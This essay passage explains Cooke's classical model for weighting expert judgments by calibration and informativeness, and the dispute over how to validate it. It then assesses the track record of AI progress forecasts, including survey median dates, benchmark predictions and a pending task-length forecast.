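Roger Cooke developed his "classical model" to give more weight to experts with narrow ranges, but only if the truth falls inside those ranges about as often as the experts expect. An analyst asks each expert about the quantities of interest and also asks test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each question, the expert gives three values, which she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

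These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If there are 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer in the lowest bin, nine in each of the middle two and one in the highest. The analyst measures the mismatch with

2N Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers in each bin and p is the expected share. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by bad luck. A separate information score rises as the expert's ranges get narrower. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and analysts can exclude anyone whose calibration score is too low.

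The table shows three hypothetical experts. Two of them give narrow ranges, with an information score of 2 instead of 1.

| Expert | True answers in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Skilled | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 2 | 1.24 |
| Overconfident | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 2 | 0.0003 |

The skilled expert gets slightly more weight than the cautious one because her ranges are narrow and still nearly well calibrated. The overconfident expert gets almost no weight because half of the true answers fall outside his ranges, which are as narrow as hers and would look like knowledge in an ordinary survey.

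In a 2017 paper on 33 studies, Abigail Colson and Cooke reported that Cooke's method beat a simple average of the experts' distributions in all but one study when tested on the questions used to set the weights. This is a weak test, since the weights were set using the same answers. Colson and Cooke also set the weights with 80% of the test questions and checked the method on the remaining 20%. It had the higher combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times.

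The dispute is mostly about tests of this second kind. Robert Clemen had earlier left out one question at a time, predicted it with weights from the others and found that weighting had no significant advantage over a simple average. Cooke objected that this test is unfair to his method because leaving out a question on which an expert did badly raises that expert's weight in predicting that same question.

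This objection seems right, but Colson and Cooke's own results also show a drawback to weighting. On new questions, the weighted combinations were less well calibrated than simple averages, scoring about three quarters as high. They scored higher overall because they were about twice as informative, and the method's combined score multiplies calibration by informativeness. A government that mainly fears unpleasant surprises might reasonably prefer the simple average.

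This also assumes that an expert who does well on the test questions will do well on the real ones. For volcanoes or food safety, an analyst can choose test questions that closely resemble the real ones. For extinction from AI, the closest available test questions are about AI progress over a few years. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with long-term risk estimates.

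### What AI forecasters got wrong

AI researchers' median date for a 50% chance of machines that outperform people at every task was 2059 in the 2022 AI Impacts survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey, and 2042 in December 2024. The 12-year shift between the first two surveys happened in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The shift shows that a stable median can be weak evidence that a field knows the answer. The median date had moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2059. The shift doesn't show whether the researchers came to agree more with one another.

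Repeated changes in the same direction may also mean that forecasters learn too slowly. Hammitt and Shlyakhter explain that a person can expect new evidence to change her estimate, but can't know in advance which way it will go. If a researcher gives a 40% chance that machines reach this level by 2047 and is sure that she will say 50% next year, she should say 50% now. The median date has become earlier in each of the three surveys since the first, which would happen one time in eight if earlier and later were equally likely. This is only weak evidence of slow learning, especially as the surveys had different respondents.

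The outcomes of some shorter-term forecasts are already known. In the 2016 survey, researchers expected that by 2026 AI would write high-school essays as well as people could. Language models could probably do that by 2023. In 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI systems would do on several tests by mid-2022. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to rise from about 7% to 13%. It rose to about 50%, which they had considered very unlikely. But progress was slower than they expected on a test of whether image recognition withstands deliberate tampering.

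One of the most useful comparisons for LEAP's forecasts can't be completed until the end of 2026. The panel's groups forecast how long a software task AI systems will be able to complete at that point with 80% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The groups' medians were close, between 3 and 3.5 hours. A reliable measurement above 3.5 hours before the year ends would already show that all the medians were too low.

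The groups' medians can be this close even if individual forecasters disagree widely, so the outcome will show only how far each median was from the truth. To learn whether the members were too confident, the Forecasting Research Institute would have to check, over many questions, how often the true value fell inside each member's range.

### What separated the good cases from the bad

Independent methods helped when the people using them didn't try to reach the same number. In the 1930s, physicists measured the speed of light by several methods but had one accepted value to aim for. Physicists now sometimes use blind analysis to avoid steering toward an expected value. They hide the result from themselves until they have finished correcting for errors, for instance by having a computer add a secret number to it. Isaac recommends this for measurements at the limits of precision. Others wait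 for confirmation. When new results promised to make the uncertainties of the constants five to seven times smaller, Taylor and Cohen (1990), in *Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants*, wanted other experiments to confirm the results before anyone adopted new values.

Feedback helped when it came from something the forecasters couldn't adjust. The radar engineers couldn't change the distance between two surveyed points to fit the official speed of light. Governments that relied on ozone models had little feedback of this kind until scientists noticed the ozone loss over Antarctica. AI researchers now get regular feedback on forecasts of test scores, but not on whether a much more capable system would turn against people.

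Narrow ranges deserved trust when forecasters had tested similar ranges against outcomes, as weather forecasters do every day and as Cooke's method requires. Without such a record, a narrow range may still be useful, because it is easier to prove wrong. Bokulich and Bocchi describe how the physicists who took over Birge's work refused to add a safety margin to their error bars, because wider bars would have hidden the discrepancies they were looking for. If Birge had given the speed of light an error of 20 km/s instead of 4, the radar measurements would have seemed to confirm his value. A panel that puts the risk of extinction between 8% and 12% also gives a narrow range, but no measurement before 2100 could contradict it as directly.
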